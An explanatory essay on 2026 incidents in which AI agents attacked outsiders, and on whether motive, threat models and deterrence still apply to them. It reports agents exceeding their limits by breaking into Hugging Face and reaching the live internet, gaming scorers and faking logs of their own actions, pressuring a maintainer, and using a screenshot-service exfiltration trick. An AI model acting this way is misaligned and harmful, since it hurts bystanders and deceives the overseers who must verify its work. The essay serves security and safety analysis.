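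In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, apparently as a way into the simulated network. It researched the volunteers who ran the project and used several invented identities to pressure a real reviewer to approve the code, but the reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases little more than human vigilance prevented it.

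AISI's explanation resembles OpenAI's, with one complication. Mistakes in the instructions had led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within the rules, but agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Fixing broken tasks would therefore remove only one cause. AISI also can't say exactly when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, and its evidence on this is mixed.

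Outside of tests, an AI agent has also attacked a person who got in its way. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent researched him and published a blog post attacking his character and motives. As in the tests, a person blocked the agent's task, and public pressure offered another way to complete it. This case is harder to classify, however, because the person running the agent was anonymous and outsiders cannot check everything that person told it.

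Sometimes an agent attacks an outsider because it doesn't know where the exercise ends. OpenAI (2026) describes a hacking test at Irregular in which the target's invented name happened to match a real web address. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. The website's owner still suffered an attack, and better training in respecting limits might not have prevented it.

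On 20 September, after the July intrusion, an OpenAI agent training on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the work was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

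### Whether people had asked for the attack

One might object that people set the hostile aim behind the July intrusion and the agents merely widened the list of targets. OpenAI told its agents to hack something, switched off the filters that would have stopped them and used a model trained not to give up. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software setup of its commercial product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

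The objection stretches the meaning of "hostile aim". OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, on programs meant to be attacked, and its instructions ruled out other methods. If a fire brigade burns down a practice house and the flames spread next door, the brigade is responsible for the damage, but nobody would say it had ordered an attack on the neighbours. Unlike a fire, which spreads to whatever is nearest, the agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it held something they could use, and that difference matters for security.

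The episodes in May are a stronger answer. OODA Loop's *What Happened* points out that the first models to build a message board and share ways to cheat were in training, "without the excuse" of a hacking test. Their tasks involved a spreadsheet and a protein file. The agent that got onto the internet in September was doing a search task, and Irregular's agents were doing office work. Evidently, an agent that runs into an obstacle can end up using somebody else's login without being told to hack anything.

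The objection is much better at explaining how far the July attack went. In the known cases where the task did not involve hacking, the consequences for outsiders were small. Agents attacked outsiders persistently and skillfully at Hugging Face and in AISI's tests, but there people had asked the agents to hack and had removed safeguards. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, although people are less likely to notice it there.

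The hundredfold reduction is also less comforting now that companies run so many agents. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them in July, and about 700 joined the attack. As a crude estimate, dividing by 100 leaves seven. The real number might be lower, because most of the 700 followed others and a smaller group might never have formed. But even a few agents could be enough, since a single agent found both the logins and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

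## What a motive tells a defender, and what is lost without one

Defenders use an attacker's motive to predict whom the attacker will target, what they will take, how much damage they will avoid, and when they will stop. A ransomware gang wants money, so it picks victims who can pay, locks the files they need most, keeps those files recoverable so that it has something to sell, and moves on once it has the ransom. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is the best test so far of whether anyone could predict these things about AI agents, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterwards.

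### Targets and stolen data

In early July, Hugging Face might have listed data thieves and foreign spies as likely attackers, but probably not AI agents taking a test at another AI company. The agents became interested in the site because it stores material about AI hacking tests. According to METR, the agent that started the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face on 9 July, which recorded another model's attempts at a similar test called CyberGym. It asked whether any other agent had a login. Anyone who knew what the agents were working on could have guessed that they would look at Hugging Face, but nobody at Hugging Face knew about their task.

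The agents also acted on guesses that seem to have been wrong. Some thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the programs they had to attack, and METR could not determine why they thought so. A defender trying to predict targets from an agent's objective would therefore also need to predict the agent's mistakes, because it might break into a company that has nothing useful to it.

Other victims were merely convenient. In an update to its first report on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used logins already exposed online to get into four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read what was in the other two. Bollinger and colleagues had anticipated this in a profile of a hypothetical AI agent that escapes its developer's control, where they describe the victims as "incidental to the goal". This part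 of the problem is not new, since human hackers also use bystanders' machines, as in Lin's example of 84-year-old Karen.

It is easier to predict what an agent will steal than what it will do with the stolen data, because passwords and keys help with almost any task. A spy would keep the data secret, and an extortionist would hold it back as leverage. The agents at Hugging Face sometimes put private data in public places, apparently because that was a convenient way to pass it around. A company's data can therefore leak even when nobody wants to leak it. OpenAI found that one agent had copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Another agent encrypted a 16-megabyte archive of test material, split it into five parts and posted them publicly.

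### Damage and stopping

Ransomware gangs keep data recoverable because, as the security company Cyderes points out, a victim whose data is destroyed is worthless to them. An agent doesn't have this reason to preserve data and may destroy a database if that helps with its task, much as the coding agent at Amazon deleted a live system to fix a bug. Some of the agents in the July test tried to crash the programs they were supposed to attack, so that an easier version would load instead.

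An agent may hold back for other reasons. It needs a server to keep running while it searches it, and its training may have made it reluctant to destroy things. METR describes an agent that held a key with which it could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's running servers. It decided against this on ethical grounds, but went on using stolen logins. A defender could hardly have predicted that the agent would reject one and continue the other, and it would be rash to rely on the next agent making the same choice.

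The agents' attitude to detection was just as odd. At least a fifth of those METR studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool only the automated scorer. NIST's intent scale treats concern about detection as a clue to an adversary's goals. These agents worked hard to evade a check that OpenAI never ran, and there is little evidence that they tried to evade human reviewers.

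The agents worked out how to generate correct answers to the test on the first night but carried on for days, according to evidence METR published in August. This does not support Cyderes's argument, made a month earlier, that the attack ended because the agents had the answers and so had met their objective. Most of the attackers stopped because something ended their runs. Some of the rest noticed that their logins no longer worked and decided to wait.

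An AI agent stops when its run ends, a limit that human attackers don't have, but other agents may continue its work. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget for reasoning. The new agent then directed much of the group's research into cheating. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service.

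### The argument that intent is optional

Cyderes concluded from the incident that "intent is now optional." Until recently, it argues, a skilled attack implied a motivated person whom defenders could study, anticipate and eventually name. Now an AI agent can supply the skill without anyone wanting anything from the victim. Defenders who start by asking who would attack them, and why, would therefore miss such an attack.

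Among other measures, Cyderes recommends monitoring and incident response, which it sells, but its claim is fairly modest. It accepts that many attackers will still want something specific from their victims. It also concedes that skilled attacks without harmful intent are not new, since the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers in 1988 although its author meant no harm. It describes its more alarming scenario, in which an agent attacks thousands of organisations and never stops, as an extrapolation, not a forecast.

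Bollinger and colleagues had reached a similar view in June 2026, a few weeks before the intrusion, in their study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They reviewed the methods of threat intelligence, which is the study of attackers, and interviewed 14 specialists. They concluded that threat intelligence analysts assume attackers have "legible goals", which can be reconstructed from an attacker's ideology, finances, political allegiance or past operations. An AI agent pursuing a badly specified objective may behave logically and still make no sense to these analysts.

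One experienced investigator compared a rogue AI agent with a newly discovered group backed by Russia. Analysts may know nothing about the group itself, but they can draw on decades of writing about Russia to infer what the group is likely to want. They have no comparable background for a rogue AI agent, which the investigator called "a decontextualised threat" and likened to an alien invasion.

The paper itself says this goes too far for many likely cases. An agent that a bank or a defence ministry has installed has a stated objective, permissions and people it reports to, all of which investigators can study as they would with a human insider. Whether an agent's goal can be worked out therefore depends partly on who is investigating. OpenAI had the instructions, the scoring method and the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had a log of what the intruders did.

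The paper's main example is also weaker than it looks. An agent attacked a software maintainer's reputation after he rejected its code, and the paper says this behaviour did not fit models of human attackers. But people often try to discredit those who turn them down. An analyst who knew that the agent wanted its code accepted would have had little trouble understanding the attack, which was surprising only because software carried it out.

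### Three accounts of what the agents wanted

After the July intrusion, it took six weeks and several investigations to establish what the agents had been trying to do. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting, and suggested that the agents ran either on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open model that had none. It also reported the attack to the police. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it fitted a criminal with a powerful new tool.

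On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It said they had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, the hacking test, and had broken in to steal the solutions. In a later summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face also described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by taking the answers.

METR's report of 26 August again changed the account of the agents' motive. By then the investigators knew that the agents could already generate a correct answer to any task. One agent had suggested the method within an hour of the first message on the board, and another had later confirmed it against a real answer. But the agents believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer too early. Their main aim at Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so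 that they could fool it.

METR based this partly on its sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at the peak. Its AI classifier labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, the classifier labeled about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and says the two motives were often difficult to tell apart.

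The accounts overlap, because an agent that already had the right answer might still want a worked solution so it could copy the steps and look as if it had earned the answer. OpenAI's technical report in August still describes the agents as looking for solutions. METR's account is more convincing on the main motive, since it explains why agents that held valid answers kept going. But neither account shows that every agent had a clear plan. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers knew that another agent had searched one set of records and found nothing. It hoped other records might contain something new, even if every attempt recorded in them had failed.

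These agents were in one respect easier to understand than a criminal, because they left a written record of their reasoning. But a victim could not have used that record during an attack, because it belonged to OpenAI and analysing it took METR's team roughly $400,000 worth of computing credit.

Knowing the objective might not have helped Hugging Face much. If its staff had thought the agents wanted test answers, they could have locked down private datasets about hacking tests. If they had thought the agents wanted the scorer, they would have had to protect something Hugging Face may not have held. Neither theory would have led them to protect the keys for the staff messaging system, which the agents also took.

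The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed recommended looking for objectives that don't match the attacker's skill, such as a trivial goal pursued with the abilities of a state intelligence service. The July attack fits this description very well in hindsight. But defenders have to know the purpose to notice the mismatch, and nobody at Hugging Face knew it on 16 July.

### Using an objective in place of a motive

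One reply to Cyderes is that an objective can serve the same purpose as a motive. Detectives traditionally consider whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies the same three criteria to AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored those models.

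METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It defined the three parts of the question like this:

- Means are the harmful actions that the agents are capable of.
- Motive is whether the agents might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

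The report, published in May 2026, concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing the report, gives acquiring more computing power as an example of a goal such agents might pursue.

METR defines motive as a tendency, which testers can estimate by giving a model many tasks and watching what it does. This avoids the question of whether an agent really wants anything. It is in some ways better evidence than defenders have about people, since nobody can put a foreign spy through the same situation many times. The exercise was a voluntary pilot, and any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so it is a weak check on the companies. But it does show that testers can assess an agent's motive in this sense.

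A defender who knows an agent's tendencies can predict that it may attack, but not whom. Predicting the target requires knowing the agent's particular task, which the operator usually knows. OpenAI's records show that on 26 May, six weeks before the intrusion, agents doing unrelated research found six exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent then set up a small relay for web traffic there. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but anyone who had examined those records at the time could have learned that its agents found Hugging Face useful. Hugging Face could not have examined them, so developers and operators are much better placed to predict a target than the organisations their agents might attack.

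### Methods that never relied on motive

The other reply is that much of computer security never depended on motive. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an imaginary adversary that cryptographers still use to test protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages. The adversary controls the whole network and can read, block, alter, replay or invent any message, but it cannot break the encryption without the key. A protocol passes the test only if no sequence of these actions reveals the secret it protects. The result doesn't depend on why an attacker acts, so it holds equally for a spy, a bored student and an AI agent.

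However, the result covers only the design. On 26 June an agent sent OpenAI's package service a forged administrator pass with an invalid signature. The service should have rejected the pass, but a software flaw made it return a new one with a valid signature, so the agent did not need to break any encryption.

STRIDE, a method that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in 1999, is closer to everyday engineering. Its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat. Engineers draw a diagram of a system and ask, for each part, whether each kind of threat could occur there. They don't need to know who might be responsible. The findings of OpenAI and METR include an example of every kind:

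| Kind of threat | What it means | What agents did in the summer of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | Used Hugging Face users' exposed logins |
| Tampering | Changing data or software | Replaced a trusted software package in OpenAI's storage with their own version, though nothing is known to have run it |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving a reliable record | Faked entries in the records of their own actions |
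| Information disclosure | Revealing private data | Uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return private files |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Overloaded OpenAI's package service until it stopped working |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more control than allowed | Went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator control of several groups of servers |

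Attack trees, which Schneier popularised in the same year, require an attacker's goal but not the reason for it, so they work just as well if the attacker is an AI agent. The analyst writes the goal at the top, such as reading a private dataset, and branches down through the ways of achieving it. One branch might be stealing a login, which could mean bribing an employee or finding a password online.

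Motive usually returns to the analysis when the analyst prunes the attack tree. A large tree has too many branches to defend, so analysts cut those that look too expensive, risky or tedious for the attackers they have in mind. An agent may take those routes anyway. In July, an agent that needed an indirect path to get data out of Hugging Face used one that few analysts would have kept in the tree. It packed a small web page into a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The page fetched and displayed the data, and the agent decoded the screenshot to recover a set of cloud storage keys.

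### Which threat models the argument affects

The argument that an attack doesn't require intent most weakens the case for methods that start with a list of enemies, such as MITRE's pairing of attacker types with typical aims and NIST's ratings for intent and targeting. These methods still work when a person wants the attack, as in most of the AI-run attacks that investigators have described. But they don't cover an agent whose task has no connection with the victim.

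Methods that describe how an attack unfolds are less exposed, but not equally so. Bollinger and colleagues compared three that threat analysts commonly use:

- The Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into stages, from scouting to the final objective. They consider it the hardest to adapt, because an agent may not follow any such sequence.
- The Diamond Model describes an attack by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. It copes better, since analysts can fill in the infrastructure and capability from what they observe and leave the adversary's intent blank.
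- MITRE's ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They like its structure but think its contents are too closely tied to human habits.

The July intrusion suggests that Bollinger and colleagues were too pessimistic about ATT&CK. According to Cyderes, once the agents had a foothold in Hugging Face, their actions fitted ATT&CK as well as a human intruder's would have. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also says that the attacker's speed and autonomy are new, "not the moves it makes". Bollinger and colleagues were right about one gap, though. They had proposed a new category for AI systems that hide the true extent of their activity from their overseers, and the faked records in July come close to that.

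The familiar protections still work too. SANS recommends giving each account as little access as possible, using logins that expire quickly and watching for automated accounts that behave strangely. OpenAI also endorses the security basics, and its main advice on threat models is about attackers' abilities rather than their motives. It says organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, proceeds in a straight line or is limited by human attention.

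Without a motive, defenders mainly lose a way to decide what to fix first. At the company that makes control units for power grids, a STRIDE review might produce several hundred possible problems. Knowing what its three likely attackers want helps the company rank these problems. But an agent looking for a missing file might start with any of them.

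## Whether punishment can deter an AI agent

The threat of prison or dismissal may keep some people from ever attempting an attack, which leaves defenders with fewer attacks to stop. An AI agent has no freedom, money or career to lose. It may still have something to protect, such as its score on a test, and some evidence suggests that agents respond to penalties that affect their objective. In the July 2026 intrusion, however, the agents responded largely by trying to fool the scorer. Clear instructions and an easy way to stop have worked better in experiments, at least with some models.

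### Gains, costs and expected punishment

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) sets out the standard economic account of the choice that a threat is meant to influence. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Becker thought this made special theories of the criminal mind unnecessary. In his account, criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs.

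Becker writes the value of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Y is the gain, p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. For someone who is indifferent to risk, U is simply the money itself, and the expression reduces to Y − p × f. Writing b for the gain and adding a cost c, the person attacks if

b > c + p × f

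The cost c covers the effort of the attack and whatever the attacker gives up to carry it out. The last term is the expected punishment. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), which builds on Becker's essay, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one in ten chance of conviction, an expected punishment of $100.

Some invented numbers show how the sum changes when the attacker is an AI agent.

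| Attacker | Gain (b) | Cost (c) | Chance of punishment (p) | Punishment (f) | b − c − p × f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person working by hand | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 40 | −3 | Stays out |
| Person using AI agents | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 40 | −2.1 | Stays out |
| Agent with nothing to lose | 10 | 0.1 | Any | None | 9.9 | Attacks |
| Agent that can lose only its score | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | Attacks |

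The person in the second row has delegated the work to AI agents, which makes the attack much cheaper. But they still face prison, so the threat of punishment still deters them. With these numbers, they would attack once the chance of punishment fell below about 25%, compared with 22.5% for someone working by hand. Cheap labour therefore matters less here than whether the police can find the person responsible.

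The penalty makes no difference in the third row. If a legislature raised the prison term for hacking from five years to fifty, the agent would still gain 9.9 from the attack.

The agent in the fourth row loses its score if the scorer catches it cheating. The scorer catches 90% of attempts, but each success brings 10 points, so the average gain is 1 point for an effort of 0.1. Few police forces catch 90% of offenders, yet even at that rate the agent does better by cheating than by giving up. The detection rate would have to reach 99% before the two were equal. The scorer can't impose a harsher penalty either, because the most it can do is take away the points the agent was trying to gain.

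Deterrence depends just as much on what the agent could have earned honestly. An agent with a 60% chance of solving its task properly gives up an expected 6 points if it cheats instead. This raises its expected loss from attacking from 0.1 to 6.1 points, which is more than it can expect to gain. An agent with an impossible task gives up nothing by cheating, which may help explain why nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July were ones that no model had solved. A small reward for reporting a broken task might also deter the attack. If the reward were one point, attacking would leave the agent 0.1 points worse off than reporting.

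An agent may never do this sum, but training that rewards high scores can leave it behaving roughly as if it had.

Becker also discusses judges' common belief that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. In the simple formula, the two are interchangeable, since halving the probability of punishment and doubling its severity leaves the expected punishment the same. Becker shows that certainty matters more only if offenders like taking risks. It is unclear whether AI agents have a similar attitude to risk, so lessons from human criminals may not apply to them.

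### The penalty that agents expected in July

The agents in the July intrusion expected a penalty for cheating. According to METR, their instructions said that an agent would fail if it used anything other than the specified weakness. The agents had also read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would check their records. OpenAI never ran this check, so the episode shows the effect of the threat alone.

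The threat changed the agents' behaviour by discouraging them from submitting the correct answers they had learned to generate on the first night. Submitting them was the simplest way to cheat, and it would have spoiled OpenAI's measurements but harmed nobody else.

But most of the agents neither gave up nor returned to honest work. METR believes attempts to fool or tamper with the scoring accounted for most of the activity on the message board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of those attempts. One agent that coordinated hundreds of others devoted more than 15% of its assignments to altering the agents' own records. The prospect of a penalty, which OpenAI never imposed, had prevented a minor offence but contributed to a serious one.

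Stigler described a related problem in human law, where punishments have to leave an offender with a reason not to do something worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence. If the penalty for stealing five dollars is losing a hand, Stigler writes, the thief "had just as well take $5,000". Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, study how penalties should rise with harm when authorities monitor every level of an activity equally but can vary the punishment. They conclude that expected penalties for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

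In July, the agents thought they faced something like Stigler's penalty for theft, because an agent that had seen its answer too early seemed to have lost its score whatever it did next. Other agents exploited this. The main coordinator often assigned a long-running agent to recruit agents that had little of their computing allowance left and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances. One recruiter told an agent that it had already seen its answer, so there was "NO scoring value loss".

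By contrast, agents sometimes warned newcomers with clean records not to look at the answers, and they advised one agent that had not yet seen its answer against a risky trial. This fits marginal deterrence, which predicts more caution from those who still have something to lose. However, METR describes individual cases and did not measure how much more risk the disqualified agents took.

The theory fits less well where agents risk their own score to benefit others. Some agents set up experiments that would send information to the board only after they had finished their own task and stopped running, so they could not benefit from the results. A malfunction might also have made them fail their task. One agent reasoned that this would be altruistic. Threatening an agent with the loss of its score has little effect if it is willing to give up that score for the group.

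A developer could restore some marginal deterrence by grading the penalties. If an agent that has seen its answer could still earn 5 points by admitting it and stopping, it would risk losing those points by going on to attack another company for an expected gain of 0.9. But this also reduces the penalty for looking at the answer, so more agents might do it. The scheme also requires a scorer that can tell a small offence from a large one.

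### Sanctions in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested sanctions more directly, in a simulated town of ten AI agents. The agents could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. All ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier Grok model had produced the most violent town in another team's simulation.

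In some runs, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the simulation punished the offender if the report was proven. One version based the chance of proof on Australian police figures, which ranged from about 7% for arson to 49% for intimidation. In the other version, a signed record of every action ensured that any genuine report could be proven. The researchers truthfully told the agents which rules applied.

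Sanctions did not reform the agents that received them. When agents could report crimes from anywhere in town, the sanctioned agent committed another crime after 18 of 21 sanctions in the first version and 31 of 36 in the second, typically one hour of simulated time later. Of the eight sanctions that were not followed by another crime, seven came in the last two hours of a run, when the offender had almost no time left. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

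However, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile includes the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as further conflict, so punishment was closer to a reward than a deterrent. The high rate of reoffending therefore largely reflects one agent's unusual objective and is weak evidence about agents in general.

The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. In an earlier experiment in the same town, they committed 39 crimes over five runs with no enforcement, 18 when proof was uncertain and 9 when it was certain. Becker's formula would predict this order. Because agents had to report crimes at a police station, they reported only 54 of 527 across the two versions with enforcement. Any effect on the other nine therefore probably came more from the announced rule than from seeing it applied.

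These are small numbers, and the amount of crime varied greatly between runs with identical rules. In four of the five pairs of runs in the later experiment, the run with certain proof had fewer crimes, but Anchor committed 86% of all the crimes. The researchers also designed the record system that made proof certain. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which reduces the risk that they picked favourable results.

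Models behave quite differently when asked to play people. *Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulation in which models played members of the public and decided whether to commit crimes. Simulated crime rose sharply when the models were told that "people rarely get in trouble for it". It fell as the stated punishment increased, and reached zero in all three scenarios once serious consequences were likely.

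That result shows that models have learned how punishment affects people, but it is weak evidence that a threat would affect a model carrying out its own task. A model has a reason to act afraid of prison when it is playing an ordinary citizen, but it may have no such reason when it is told to stir up conflict or pass a test.

### Penalties during training

Developers can change what an agent will later try to do by setting its scores during training, a power no police force has over people. A model trained this way may learn either to do the task or to get high scores from whatever grades it. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

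*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes a way to distinguish reward-seeking from doing what users or developers want. The researchers trained models on invented documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewarded, so that those beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They could then count how often the models followed each.

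They applied the method to partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. The abstract in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* reports that these versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. A model like this has the grader's approval to lose, so a penalty could deter it from anything it expects the grader to notice, but it may misbehave where it thinks the grader won't notice. The study used unfinished versions of one model, so it does not show how common this is in commercial products.

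During training, the developer can also set penalties larger than the loss of a score. If a detected attack scores −10 points instead of zero, the agent in the last row of the table faces a punishment of 20, and its expected result falls from 0.9 to −8.1. In theory, a harsh enough penalty can make up for poor detection. If the grader catches only 30% of attacks, the penalty would have to be just over 33 points.

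The formula leaves out a side effect of poor detection. The other 70% of attacks still earn a reward, so training may teach the agent to avoid detection instead of avoiding attacks. The July transcripts hint at this. The agents put great effort into disguising their actions but made little apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with full access would have seen both. METR isn't sure why. One explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, so the models may have learned to act as if no scorer would read it. If that is right, punishing models for suspicious reasoning could teach them to conceal it, and investigators would lose some of their best evidence.

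### Instructions and a way to stop

OpenAI found a much larger effect without adding a penalty. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell a hundredfold when it replaced the brief, generic instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and software of Codex, its commercial coding product. These encourage the model to stay within bounds and prevent harm.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the figure is the best result, not an average. OpenAI also changed the software and the instructions together, so the experiments do not show how much the wording contributed. The July instructions also set limits, and many agents understood them but went on anyway.

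Instructions like those in Codex change what counts as doing the task well, so that an attack on an outsider no longer brings the gain b, whereas a threat adds a penalty for attacking. This effect depends on training that has made following instructions one of the model's goals.

An earlier study, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), measured how often individual models cheat on programming tasks. The researchers took standard tasks and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written descriptions, which meant an honest solution would always fail. They told the models to follow the descriptions, so any model that passed had cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

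The researchers then varied the instructions. In a loose version, they told the model to write the program without changing the tests. In the strictest version, they told it to stop and explain the problem if the tests were flawed, and not to force the code to pass them. In a further experiment, they let the model end its run immediately by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human help.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
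|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short programs | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Larger software projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Larger software projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for help | Larger software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for help | Larger software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

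Stricter wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short programs but made only a modest difference on larger projects, where giving the model a way to stop helped much more. GPT-5 already had instructions to stop when the tests were flawed, but the setup kept returning failed work and asking for another attempt. Once the model was able to stop, it usually did. A similar option might have helped the July agents, since several of those that considered telling a human about the attack saw no easy way to reach one.

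GPT-5 and o3 often asked for help, even though nobody had promised them points for it and asking ended their run. A simple account in which models cheat whenever cheating raises their expected score cannot explain this. Having the option to ask for help made models slightly worse at the original, solvable tasks, presumably because they sometimes asked too soon.

The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so developers can't assume it will work on every model. The study also used models from 2025, and their cheating stayed inside the project they were working on. It doesn't show whether a way out would work as well on an agent that has already broken into someone else's server.

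Also, only the agent's operator can take these measures. OpenAI could have given its agents stricter instructions and someone to report to, but Hugging Face could not have done either. In a delegated attack, the operator wants the agent to continue and has no reason to offer it a way out.

### Deterring or bargaining with a more capable system

The argument so far concerns agents whose developer can still switch them off. Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence makes sense against a powerful AI outside human control, though they think it may remain viable in other situations. For the uncontrolled case, they recommend preparation instead, with governments monitoring for such systems and studying them on a machine with no network connection. They also recommend setting up dedicated response teams in advance. They want to stop training AI models on the methods defenders use to detect malicious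 behaviour, which they compare to handing an enemy one's war plans.

They confuse two obstacles to deterrence, an attacker having nothing to lose and nobody being able to punish it. They describe the AI as "self-preserving", but a system that wants to survive has something to lose, which Schelling said a threat requires. It might still be impossible to deter, because it could copy itself and secure its own computing power so that nobody could carry out the threat.

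Generous and colleagues are right, then, only if the AI doesn't value anything people could threaten to take away, or if people can't carry out the threat. The July agents were closer to the first case. OpenAI could end their runs, but that would have been a weak threat because the agents expected to stop running as soon as they submitted an answer. An AI that had escaped and wanted to keep existing would be closer to the second case, because people might be unable to shut it down.

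Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from a similar danger but propose giving AI systems more to lose. They expect artificial general intelligence, meaning human-level AI that can make and carry out long-term plans, to pursue goals that people don't share. They use game theory to argue that humans and such AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

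Some invented payoffs show the structure. In each cell, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI holds off | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans hold off | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model, humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. If the AI doesn't attack, humans get a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the AI faces the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if neither attacked.

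A threat to retaliate does not solve this problem, because a successful attack permanently disempowers or destroys the side that would retaliate. Salib and Goldstein instead propose making peace more valuable by giving AI systems basic economic rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs can trade. Each side would then lose a trading partner if it destroyed the other.

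Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 5, so holding off is now better if the other side does the same. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which brings 1, than by holding off, which brings nothing. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but only if each side believes the other will hold off.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a theory of war as failed bargaining, in which two sides fight because they misjudge each other or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. He argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs. People find it difficult to measure what an AI can do or to interpret its internal workings, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently. These problems make the kind of peace that he and Salib hope for harder to reach,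 although an AI with property to lose would at least have a reason to seek it.

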